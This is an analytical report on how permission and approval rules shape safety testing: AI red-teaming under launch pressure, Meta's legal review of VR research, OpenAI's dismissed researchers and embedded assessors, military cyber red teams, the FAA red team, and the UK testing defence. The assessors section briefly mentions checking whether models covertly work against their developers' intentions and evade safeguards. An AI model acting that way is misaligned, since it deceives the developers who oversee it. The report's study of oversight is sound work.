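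No participant in the study describes asking for permission to run a test and waiting for an answer. The closest things to approval requirements are the order to stop attacking the weather system, the keyword lists, and the test plans that contractors had to negotiate with developers and clients. A keyword list is rather like standing permission to test within very narrow limits, but no participant reports asking to go beyond one and being refused.

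These pressures could still discourage people from proposing certain tests. A contractor who has seen a successful attack provoke anger may pick a safer target next time, and a junior one is poorly placed to object. On one project six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But Ren and colleagues did not count tests or follow anyone from one project to the next, so they cannot show that this happened. They also found a deterrent unrelated to permission. Red-teamers had to look at violent and pornographic material, most of them without formal psychological support, and some men who found the work distressing moved to other duties or left.

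### Testing just before launch

Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release. By then, developers can quickly fix a problem that only needs a filter, but one that requires a new architecture means redoing months of work and missing the launch date. Managers therefore have a reason to prefer tests of a product's outer layers. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early, while the design can still change and people are less likely to see the red team as an obstacle.

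One participant tested an app that lets shoppers try on clothes and make-up virtually. The app's early results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. According to a running joke, the product director and the red team were permanently on opposite sides. The app had to meet Apple's requirement before release, so the product director had a strong interest in the result.

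Several papers from 2026 claim, with varying support, that AI developers put similar pressure on evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports second-hand, citing earlier work by Stosz and colleagues, that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains why a developer might want a short evaluation. It fits the release schedule and ties up fewer staff. Over 20 business days, the model may also change so much that evaluators end up testing something different from what customers get. But in a short evaluation, outsiders can use only basic methods and find mainly the obvious weaknesses.

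Outside evaluators are in a weak position to insist on more time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator who complains about a deadline may reasonably worry that the developer won't invite them back.

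*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and claims that developers design their internal evaluations "to confirm launch readiness" rather than to find as many failures as possible. It infers this largely from developers' commercial incentives. The Chinese interviews give the claim some support, but they come from a different group of companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that competition leads developers to treat safety work as friction, and cites safety researchers who publicly left AI companies saying that products had taken priority. Their departures are evidence of conflict inside those companies, but people who resign in protest are likely to be the most dissatisfied, and colleagues who thought the tests were adequate had no reason to say so publicly.

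The evidence for short deadlines is therefore better than the evidence that developers press for early sign-off, where somebody declares a model adequately tested before the testers think it is. Establishing early sign-off would require knowing what testing the evaluators thought necessary, what they had finished, and who decided to go ahead anyway. At least once, a developer decided not to go ahead, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests.

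### Legal review at Meta

The most direct testimony about an approval requirement comes from researchers at Meta who studied the safety of people using its virtual reality (VR) headsets. They say they needed a lawyer's permission to look for harm in their own employer's product. They mostly used surveys and interviews, so the work carried none of the danger of a cyber evaluation.

Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led user safety research in its VR division, Reality Labs, from early 2022. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee that September, he says Meta tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal research in autumn 2021 on how Meta's products harmed teenagers. By his account, Meta assigned a legal partner to each researcher in a sensitive area, and the researcher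 had to submit plans, data and reports to that partner for approval at every stage. Meta also restricted topics, questions and methods, and could halt a study already under way.

Sattizahn says Meta removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research after one of his surveys, because it considered the answers too risky to have. In that survey, 44% of VR users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, and 47% of the women said that harm in VR had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of the men.

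Cayce Savage was the only researcher on Meta's VR team who specialised in young users. Her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), describe how legal review affected her work. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, so she asked to do research with children aged 10 to 12. Meta's lawyers took several months just to find a way she might be allowed to do it, and they never gave permission. She says lawyers also rejected topics as too "sensitive", edited survey questions and reports, and controlled who could read the results.

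Savage adds that product teams and senior managers expected research to be finished as fast as possible, which made long reviews unacceptable to many researchers. If a product team needs an answer in six weeks and the legal review takes three months, the delay alone can stop the study. Savage instead used public app reviews, which gave her examples of harm to children, but she could not ask follow-up questions or work out how common the harm was.

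#### Meta's account

Meta denies most of this. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said that the claims rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Meta told The Washington Post, in replies that Savage quotes, that lawyers offer advice but never edit results and cannot approve or reject a study, and that research leaders decide what to study. The company also said that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had consulted children and parents when it created accounts for 10- to 12-year-olds. It said the changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to make research accurate and useful to product teams.

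The two accounts of who decides may both be true. Savage says that research leaders repeatedly told her team to defer to the lawyers. If they did, Meta can correctly say that its lawyers only advise, even though a researcher experiences the advice as a veto. But the accounts of editing contradict each other, since Savage and Sattizahn say that it happened and Meta says that it never does.

Meta also cites privacy law, which restricts collecting data from young children without a parent's consent. That is a good reason for a lawyer to review a plan to interview ten-year-olds, but a much weaker reason to remove questions about emotional distress from a survey of VR users.

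#### Why 180 approvals do not settle it

Meta's main figure is nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including youth safety, approved since early 2022, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the eve of the hearing. That is about 50 a year, so Meta was not refusing all research of this kind. But the figure does not separate studies of children from studies of adults, or show how much studies changed before approval.

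Not every approved study took place. Savage had proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to estimate users' ages, which Meta approved and later cancelled. Whistleblower Aid, which represents the researchers, says an approved age-verification project ended abruptly after reaching Meta's top leadership. Meta says research leaders dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and a prompt asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved Horton.

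The count also leaves out studies that researchers never proposed, which is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta's researchers proposed 190 studies under legal review and Meta approved 180, or about 95%. Those figures would be the same whether the researchers would have proposed 300 studies without a lawyer involved, in which case the review discouraged 110 proposals, or 190, in which case it discouraged none.

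Telling these cases apart would require the kind of before-and-after count that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. At Meta, the comparison would also have to account for the number of researchers, because Savage says Meta was moving money and staff into Reality Labs at about that time. Total proposals could have risen even if each researcher had become more cautious.

#### What the courts have found

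Courts have since examined some of Meta's internal messages, mostly to decide whether the company could keep them confidential. *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, 23 October 2025) concerns four documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers discussed legal advice they had received about studies of teenagers on Meta's social media platforms. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research in order to reduce Meta's liability. One document described how lawyers, because of pending lawsuits, tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

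Communications with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client sought the advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that this had happened, and stated that the court was not deciding whether it actually had. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", which would not answer a complaint about studies that never began.

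In July 2026 the DC Court of Appeals refused Meta's request to throw out the orders requiring the company to hand over the material (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). The court refused because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. An appeals court can reach that conclusion without agreeing with the original judge.

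Federal judges have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026, one ruled that the company had not tried to destroy evidence by editing internal documents about young users. The judge let Meta keep some communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the documents (Yuan, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*, 2026). In May, another order protected messages in which lawyers had urged an employee to alter a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The judge made Meta hand over further versions of the slides but rejected the states' crime-fraud argument.

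Together, these documents are strong evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to shape research on teenagers. They do not show that a researcher needed a lawyer's permission, and none of these rulings decides what happened in Reality Labs. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has questioned whether Sattizahn's testimony is relevant to a case about social media, since he studied VR, and a judge in Los Angeles restricted it in a related case, according to the Daily Journal.

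### Reluctance to disclose what tests find

If Sattizahn's chronology is right, Meta tightened its control over research because earlier findings had become public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) anticipate a similar reaction from AI developers. They argue that developers may be reluctant to disclose the results of stress tests (attempts to defeat their own safeguards) when the safeguards prove inadequate, and warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could make developers less willing to examine their own practices closely.

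Charnock and colleagues reason from incentives and do not report a case in which an AI developer cancelled a test for this reason. Meta's history makes the mechanism more believable, but Haugen's disclosure was a leak. A company that expects to publish its results, or must send them to a regulator, may plan for that and have less reason to restrict who looks.

There are also examples of AI developers inviting scrutiny that was likely to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic let David Rein of METR attack some of its internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks, and that Rein found several new vulnerabilities. They suggest sharing the most sensitive results confidentially with trusted outsiders and publishing a summary. As they acknowledge, this limits the damage to a developer's reputation but cannot stop a regulator from deciding that its practices are inadequate.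 (Legal protection for findings is a separate remedy.)

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. The dispute is about who may tell outsiders what, and through which channels, so it is more relevant to outside assessments than to the tests OpenAI's staff run themselves.

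Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

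The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a news story about the design of its Astra model. Balesni said the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had hired to help read the records of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators asked the three OpenAI researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

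Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

In a statement of 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

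OpenAI has not published its evidence, so an outsider cannot tell which account is correct. The company has good reason to protect its model designs, and the researchers have good reason to present their dismissals as punishment for safety work. The researchers' testimony is more informative about how permission worked in practice. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. If so, the permission did not specify which channel he should use or how much contact would be too much.

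This kind of uncertainty can discourage people whatever OpenAI's motives were. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, comes from one side of a dispute, and was given within weeks of the dismissals, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, can avoid the risk of dismissal by not speaking to evaluators at all. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

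Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced at about the same time, is closer to what he is asking for. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An employee can usually apply that rule without asking anyone. At OpenAI, the three researchers feared the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to refuse outside oversight. OpenAI took on four embedded assessors the following month, although their terms include the pre-approved list of employees they may speak to freely. The assessors are well placed to notice whether staff have become more guarded, since they can record how often employees approach them, decline to talk or ask for permission first.

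## Official reports on testers who need permission

Government auditors and inspectors can demand documents and question both sides of a dispute, so their reports are often more reliable than one employee's account. The reports are most useful for judging how thorough a test was, because an inspector can record which attacks a commander ruled out. But they can't show how many more tests would have taken place under looser rules.

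### Attacks on live military networks

The US military has red teams that attack its own computer networks. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) uses them to find out whether military units could still do their jobs during a cyberattack. Many of the attacks take place during large training exercises, on networks that the military also uses for real work, so the red team needs the agreement of the exercise authority, the command or armed service that runs the exercise.

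In its report on the year to September 2014, DOT&E wrote that exercise authorities were allowing more realistic attacks than before, but that most still limited red teams to breaking in and copying information. They seldom permitted disruptive attacks, such as denial of service, which makes a system unusable. They also usually stopped red teams from using stolen information to influence the exercise. If a red team obtained a commander's plans, for example, the force playing the enemy could not act on them.

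The exercise authorities had a sensible reason to limit red teams, since shutting down the network early could ruin the exercise for everyone else. DOT&E called the limits understandable, but judged that they "minimized the value of cybersecurity actions for training and assessment". Defenders had less to detect and recover from, and could come away with a false sense of security.

The approvers had cut the part of the test that shows what happens after a break-in. Even so, red teams imitating attackers of beginner or intermediate skill put at least one mission at high risk in every exercise that DOT&E assessed. DOT&E had not yet seen a command carry out a mission while facing an advanced cyber attacker, so nobody knew how much worse an advanced attack would be.

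The following year's report partly blamed the military's weak cyber defences on commanders and services still being reluctant to build realistic cyber threats into their training, according to Federal News Network. The reluctant people here were those who approved the tests. DOT&E sponsored the tests and wanted them to go further, so its reports are good evidence that needing permission narrowed the tests, but hardly any evidence that it made testers less willing to run them.

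Official reports are also poor evidence of how often testers are refused permission. For 2014, DOT&E recorded "No Assessment Opportunity" for both European Command and the Air Force. DOT&E attributes the shortage of suitable exercises to the federal budget cuts of 2013. Although the entries look like refusals, nothing in them shows that anyone asked for permission and didn't get it.

Some attacks are too dangerous to run on a working network, whoever is in charge, so the military has cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practice. In another annual report, DOT&E wrote that ranges may be the only acceptable place for red teams to carry out the full attacks of an advanced state, and that the existing ones could not meet the expected demand. A range removes the main reason to refuse a test, much as a sandbox does for an AI model, but it may also lack some of a real network's weaknesses.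 In 2014 red teams routinely spread through real networks using stolen passwords, and a practice network with tidy, newly made accounts might not reproduce the habits that made this easy.

### Permission for the whole year

In 2014 the leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved DOT&E's proposed "Standing Ground Rules". These allowed a red team to operate against their networks all year round, in effect giving it standing authorisation. Northern Command agreed to join the following year. The programme was then called the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, and appears in later reports as Persistent Cyber Operations.

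Real attackers don't wait for a scheduled exercise, and they may spend a long time inside a network before doing anything noticeable. The ground rules let red teams act more like them and let DOT&E spread a small number of experts over more targets. According to a later DOT&E report, with longer access, red teams probed deeper into networks, and their assessments became more thorough and closer to the real threat. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E was combining these teams' work before an exercise with the work of the red teams taking part in it.

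The programme also continued during the COVID-19 pandemic. Restrictions reduced the number of assessments in fiscal 2020, but the persistent teams kept working remotely for six commands, and at the end of the year the Missile Defense Agency approved an expansion on some of its networks, according to DOT&E. Remote working probably explains most of the teams' ability to continue, although a team that needed fresh permission for each attack might well have had more trouble getting it from an organisation in lockdown. The Missile Defense Agency already had experience of the arrangement, so its decision to allow more of it suggests that the attacks had not caused unacceptable damage.

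The standing permission may not be the reason the tests improved. DOT&E was assessing its own idea. The programme also gave red teams more time, and a team with more time will usually find more even if it has to keep asking for permission. The 2014 report describes the ground rules as changing when red teams could operate, and doesn't mention any relaxation of the limits on disruptive attacks.

The number of tests also does not show whether the ground rules led to more testing. DOT&E and its partners completed about 15 assessments of commands and services in fiscal 2014 and nearly 40 in fiscal 2019, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*. But cybersecurity tests of weapons and other systems that the military was buying grew at least as fast over the same period, from 21 to more than 60. The ground rules mainly concerned the commands' networks, so something else, such as more money or more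 attention from Congress, was probably increasing both.

A shortage of people also limited the tests. In the programme's second year, DOT&E complained that private companies were hiring away red-team members while demand for them grew. In fiscal 2022, it blamed persistent shortfalls in resources and personnel for the military's limited ability to imitate attacks by other states. Permission from commanders would not have fixed those shortfalls. Similarly, an AI developer that loosened its approval rules without hiring testers or setting aside computing power could get less additional testing than it hoped for.

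### Weapons and the people who check their tests

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the cybersecurity of weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* concludes that the Pentagon probably knew of only a small part of the total vulnerabilities, because the military had not tested every programme and its tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

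Even so, testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and largely went unnoticed. According to GAO, officials in charge of the weapons still believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the results as unrealistic. Their objection was partly valid. Lawfare's *Summary* of the report notes that testers received classified specifications of their targets, which an outsider might not have, but also had less time and fewer resources than an advanced attacker would. Limits on a test can therefore reduce what testers find and give anyone who dislikes the findings a reason to call the test artificial.

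DOT&E also approves tests, but its job is to make sure that testing is adequate, whereas a commander running an exercise wants it to go smoothly. DOT&E reviews plans for testing major weapons, and in fiscal 2014 it approved cybersecurity test plans for 82 systems. A programme manager has more reason to worry about DOT&E objecting to a thin test than to a demanding one.

That check now covers fewer weapons. In May 2025 DOT&E had 173 programmes on its oversight list. It removed 90 of them after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that also cut the office's staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some removals should do no harm, because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme or merged it with another. Other programmes were removed because officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary.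 Dropping the approval requirement for those weapons may well lead to less thorough testing, because the approver's role was to ask for more tests.

DOT&E submitted its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest in the series, to Congress on 13 March 2026 (DOT&E, 2026). The programme that assesses the commands was still running, but the office had too little data to judge how well Cyber Command's main collection of cyber-warfare systems would hold up under attack. DOT&E wanted the command to schedule regular tests and invest in places to run them, so the lack of data here seems to come more from planning and money than from refusals.

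Outsiders may find this record harder to follow in future. According to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, the Pentagon had taken down the public links to the annual reports by August 2026 and described the removal as a way to strengthen operational security. The files were still at their old addresses on 17 August.

### The FAA red team before 2001

In US aviation security, the best-known complaint concerned what managers did with a red team's findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a small team that went undercover to simulate terrorist attacks on airports. Bogdan Dzakovic writes in *The Paul Revere Forum* that he had been one of its leaders since 1995. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he filed a complaint alleging that FAA security officials had deliberately covered up findings that reflected badly on the airline industry.

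The complaint went to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives disclosures from government whistleblowers. In February 2002 its head, Elaine Kaplan, concluded that there was a substantial likelihood of an abuse of authority and of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Her conclusion meant that the allegations deserved an investigation, but it did not establish that they were true. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta passed the investigation to his department's inspector general, whose office replied to Kaplan that August (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2002).

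The Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the findings to the President on 18 March 2003. It announced the official conclusion that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team. OODA Loop summarised the outcome as upholding the complaint that the FAA had disregarded security problems at airports for years. Gross mismanagement is a serious finding, but it is weaker than the deliberate cover-up that Dzakovic alleged, so the inquiry does not prove everything he said.

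In his own account, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) told the national commission on the attacks that the team breached security up to 90% of the time and that managers sometimes ordered it not to write up what it had found. The phrase "up to" suggests that 90% was the rate in its most successful tests, not the average. The orders matter more here because, if he is right, the FAA allowed the tests but kept some of the results from anyone who might have acted on them.

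An order of this kind would also mislead anyone who counted only written reports into thinking that the red team had tested less, or found less, than it had. DOT&E is better protected, because the law requires it to report to Congress every year. Commanders could limit what its red teams attacked, but could not stop it from publishing a complaint about the limits.

The FAA case also suggests that poor treatment may not quickly stop people from testing. Dzakovic spent seven years on the red team, and by his own account he and his colleagues kept breaching security while managers suppressed their warnings. But he was determined, and testing was his job. An AI researcher who tests models alongside other work could give up more easily, without being ordered to stop.

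### When a successful test is a crime

Sometimes testers need permission because the test would otherwise break the law. Many AI models can produce realistic pictures, and a responsible developer would want to know whether someone could make its model produce sexual images of children. The direct way to find out is to try, but if the model produces such an image, the tester has created illegal material in the course of finding a dangerous fault.

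In the UK, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child or a computer-generated image that looks like one. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images while testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Testers cannot know beforehand which attempts will produce an illegal image, so they face the greatest legal risk with the models that most need testing.

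A careful developer could check separately whether a model will produce adult pornography and whether it will produce ordinary pictures of children, then guess whether it would combine them. This is safer, but it does not confirm the guess or show whether a filter designed to block the combination works. The UK government gave a similar reason for changing the law, saying that without testing, developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

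#### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, describes the same problem in the US. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current laws do not adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution or properly distinguish them from malicious users, and that this frightens companies out of testing rigorously. The op-ed appeared in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent.

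Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing done under set conditions. In an op-ed, she called for immediate hearings to work out the safe harbour's scope, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that also recommends a safe harbour.

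The law mostly deters companies that would test their models, rather than offenders. In an earlier paper, Pfefferkorn pointed out that anyone can now easily generate realistic explicit images on ordinary consumer hardware. An offender at home is already breaking the law and has no compliance department, while a company's lawyers are likely to be cautious about such a serious crime. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, advises testers to imitate how offenders really misuse systems while staying within the law, but they may not be able to do both for this particular test.

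Pfefferkorn's argument is the clearest example so far of a permission problem that could reduce willingness to test, because the person running the test might face prosecution. But it rests on her reading of the law and her account of how companies react, not on a count of abandoned tests. A company that never wanted to spend money on this work could also use the law as an excuse, and a safe harbour would remove that excuse but would not fund the testing.

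#### The UK's authorised testers

In November 2025, the UK government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers, and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers could then examine a model before its release. Some campaigners thought the government should do more.

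Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that create a defence to the relevant offences. Once they have done so, they can authorise particular people or organisations, who could rely on the defence if charged over an authorised test. The defence could cover tests of ordinary models that might produce illegal material and investigations of tools that may have been built to produce it. It could also extend beyond images of children to extreme pornography and to sexual images of adults made without their consent.

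The regulations may let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition, and require testers to pay fees that cover the government's costs. These powers are reasonable given what the testers would be making. The factors that would determine how many developers apply are still undecided, including the size of the fees, the time a decision takes and whether one authorisation covers a whole programme of tests. The conditions might lead a small company to keep guessing what its model can do instead of applying to test it.

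The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 was among them, but it does not protect testers by itself. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), treats the defence as something ministers have the power to create. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that ministers have made the regulations or authorised anyone. More than a year after the announcement, British developers seem to face the same legal risk as before.

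The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate sexual images of children. That offence was not in force in late August either. It has defences for people investigating crime, for the security services and for the communications regulator, Ofcom, but none specifically for a developer testing its own model. If ministers bring the offence into force before they create the testing defence, anyone who examines a suspect tool will have another reason to hesitate.

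The scheme could eventually produce the missing evidence. If developers apply as soon as they can and then run tests they had previously avoided, the law was probably holding them back. If hardly any apply, the conditions may be too burdensome, or fear of prosecution may never have been the main obstacle. Ministers could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many applications were made, how long decisions took and how many tests followed.

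### OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors

An outside assessor of an AI company has no commander to ask, but the company decides what the assessor can see. When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November 2026, it gave each a particular subject, as ITPro reports:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It gets selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour and interventions.
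- Goodfire analyses models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it discovers.
- METR carries out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI already performs.

OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. This can include source code, copies of models from partway through training, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, which is far more than outsiders usually get. But assessors often learn what an evaluation needs only by exploring, and terms that limit access to an agreed subject make it harder to follow up something unexpected.

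Assessors have less access to employees than to documents, and the restrictions go beyond Apollo's list of pre-approved employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

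Critics compared these terms with a promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for employees outside the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but OpenAI could widen the list without waiting for them. Giving assessors full access to Slack is harder, because they would also see many private conversations unrelated to safety.

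## What economic models predict

Economic models predict how testers and approvers would behave, given assumptions about what they want and know. They can show when an approval rule would make developers more or less willing to run tests, but the size of the effect depends on quantities that no developer has published.

Approval requirements could reduce testing by making each test more expensive or by giving testers less reason to work out what to test. They could also give the decision to someone who fears blame, or produce knowledge that the company would rather not have.

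### The cost of asking

Suppose a team tests its model every T days and each test costs K, which covers staff time, computing and the effort of getting permission. Faults build up unnoticed between tests. Just after a test they cost nothing. Their daily cost then grows by h with each day that passes, so it reaches hT just before the next test and averages hT/2. Spread over the interval, the test itself costs K/T a day. The average daily cost is therefore:

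K/T + hT/2

A longer interval saves on tests but leaves faults in place for longer. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at K/T² = h/2. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/h)

Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

In an example with invented numbers, K is 2 days of staff time and h is 0.04, so the best interval is √(4/0.04), or 10 days. If an approval step adds 6 days of work, K becomes 8 and the best interval becomes √(16/0.04), or 20 days. The team tests half as often, although the model is just as dangerous and the staff are just as conscientious. Keeping the 10-day interval would bring the total burden to 1.0 staff days per day, compared with 0.8 for the 20-day interval.

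The same approval step has much less effect on a large test. If a red-team exercise already takes 50 days of staff time, adding 6 for approval lengthens the best interval between exercises by only about 6%. Requiring the same form for every test therefore discourages quick checks most, and these are often harmless.

The formula also implies fewer but larger tests. At 20-day intervals, each test has twice as many accumulated faults to find, so a company that looked only at the number of faults found per test might conclude that its testing had improved. Testers have a reason to put more into each request, because each approval takes the same amount of work however much it covers. Sending twelve questions separately would take 72 days of approval work, while sending them in three requests of four would take 18. But the tester can no longer use the answer to one question to choose the next,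 and an approver who objects to one question may hold up the other three in the request.

The best interval depends only on the ratio of K to h, so approval leads to more testing if it raises the h that testers bear by a larger proportion than it raises K. Suppose the testers bear only a quarter of the cost of undetected faults. They act as if h were 0.01 and, with K at 2, test every 20 days. A release gate that makes them bear the full cost raises their h to 0.04. Even if its paperwork doubles K to 4, they test more often than before, about every 14 days. A standing authorisation avoids most of the added paperwork, since the team gets permission once and K then falls back to 2.

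The economic model assumes that faults accumulate steadily and that each test finds all of them. Neither assumption is quite true of AI, where a new version of a system can be much more dangerous than the last. A developer would therefore do better to test when the system changes than on a fixed schedule, but it would still have reason to test less if each test became more burdensome.

### Initiative

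Even free and instant approval could discourage testers who expect the approver to decide without using their work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who choose one of several projects or none. In safety testing, each project could be a possible test. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would want to choose blindly.

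The model uses these quantities:

- b is the subordinate's gain from their own favourite project, and B is the superior's gain from theirs.
- β and α measure how far their interests agree, and each is above 0 and at most 1. On average the subordinate gets βb from the superior's favourite, and the superior gets αB from the subordinate's.
- e is the probability that the subordinate finds out what every project is worth. Raising it takes effort, which costs g(e), and each further increase costs more than the last.
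- E is the probability that the superior finds this out independently.

The superior has the final say. With probability E, the superior is informed and picks their own favourite. Otherwise, the superior does best to accept whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate's expected payoff is:

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The first term does not depend on the subordinate's effort. A small increase in e brings a gain of (1 − E)b per unit and costs g′(e), the slope of the cost curve. The subordinate stops where the two are equal:

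(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Raising E shrinks the left side of the condition (1 − E)b = g′(e), so the subordinate chooses a lower e, because g′(e) increases with e. With invented values of b = 8 and g(e) = 5e², the condition becomes e = 0.8(1 − E). The subordinate then has an 80% chance of working out the best project if the superior never intervenes, and a 40% chance if the superior intervenes half the time.

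β does not appear in the condition, so the discouragement has little to do with resentment at losing an argument. The subordinate's knowledge is useful only when the superior lacks it, even if they want much the same thing. Agreement does help indirectly, because a superior who trusts the subordinate's choices has less reason to investigate.

The same reasoning applies to approvers of tests, although when they object to a proposal they usually refuse it instead of substituting a better one. If the approver rejects proposals with probability r, the expected return on preparing one falls from b to (1 − r)b.

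#### When closer checking helps

The effect reverses when both people know in advance which action is wrong. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of a taxpayer cheating the tax authority and a manager embezzling company money. Closer checking makes these people behave better, because they already know what they should do.

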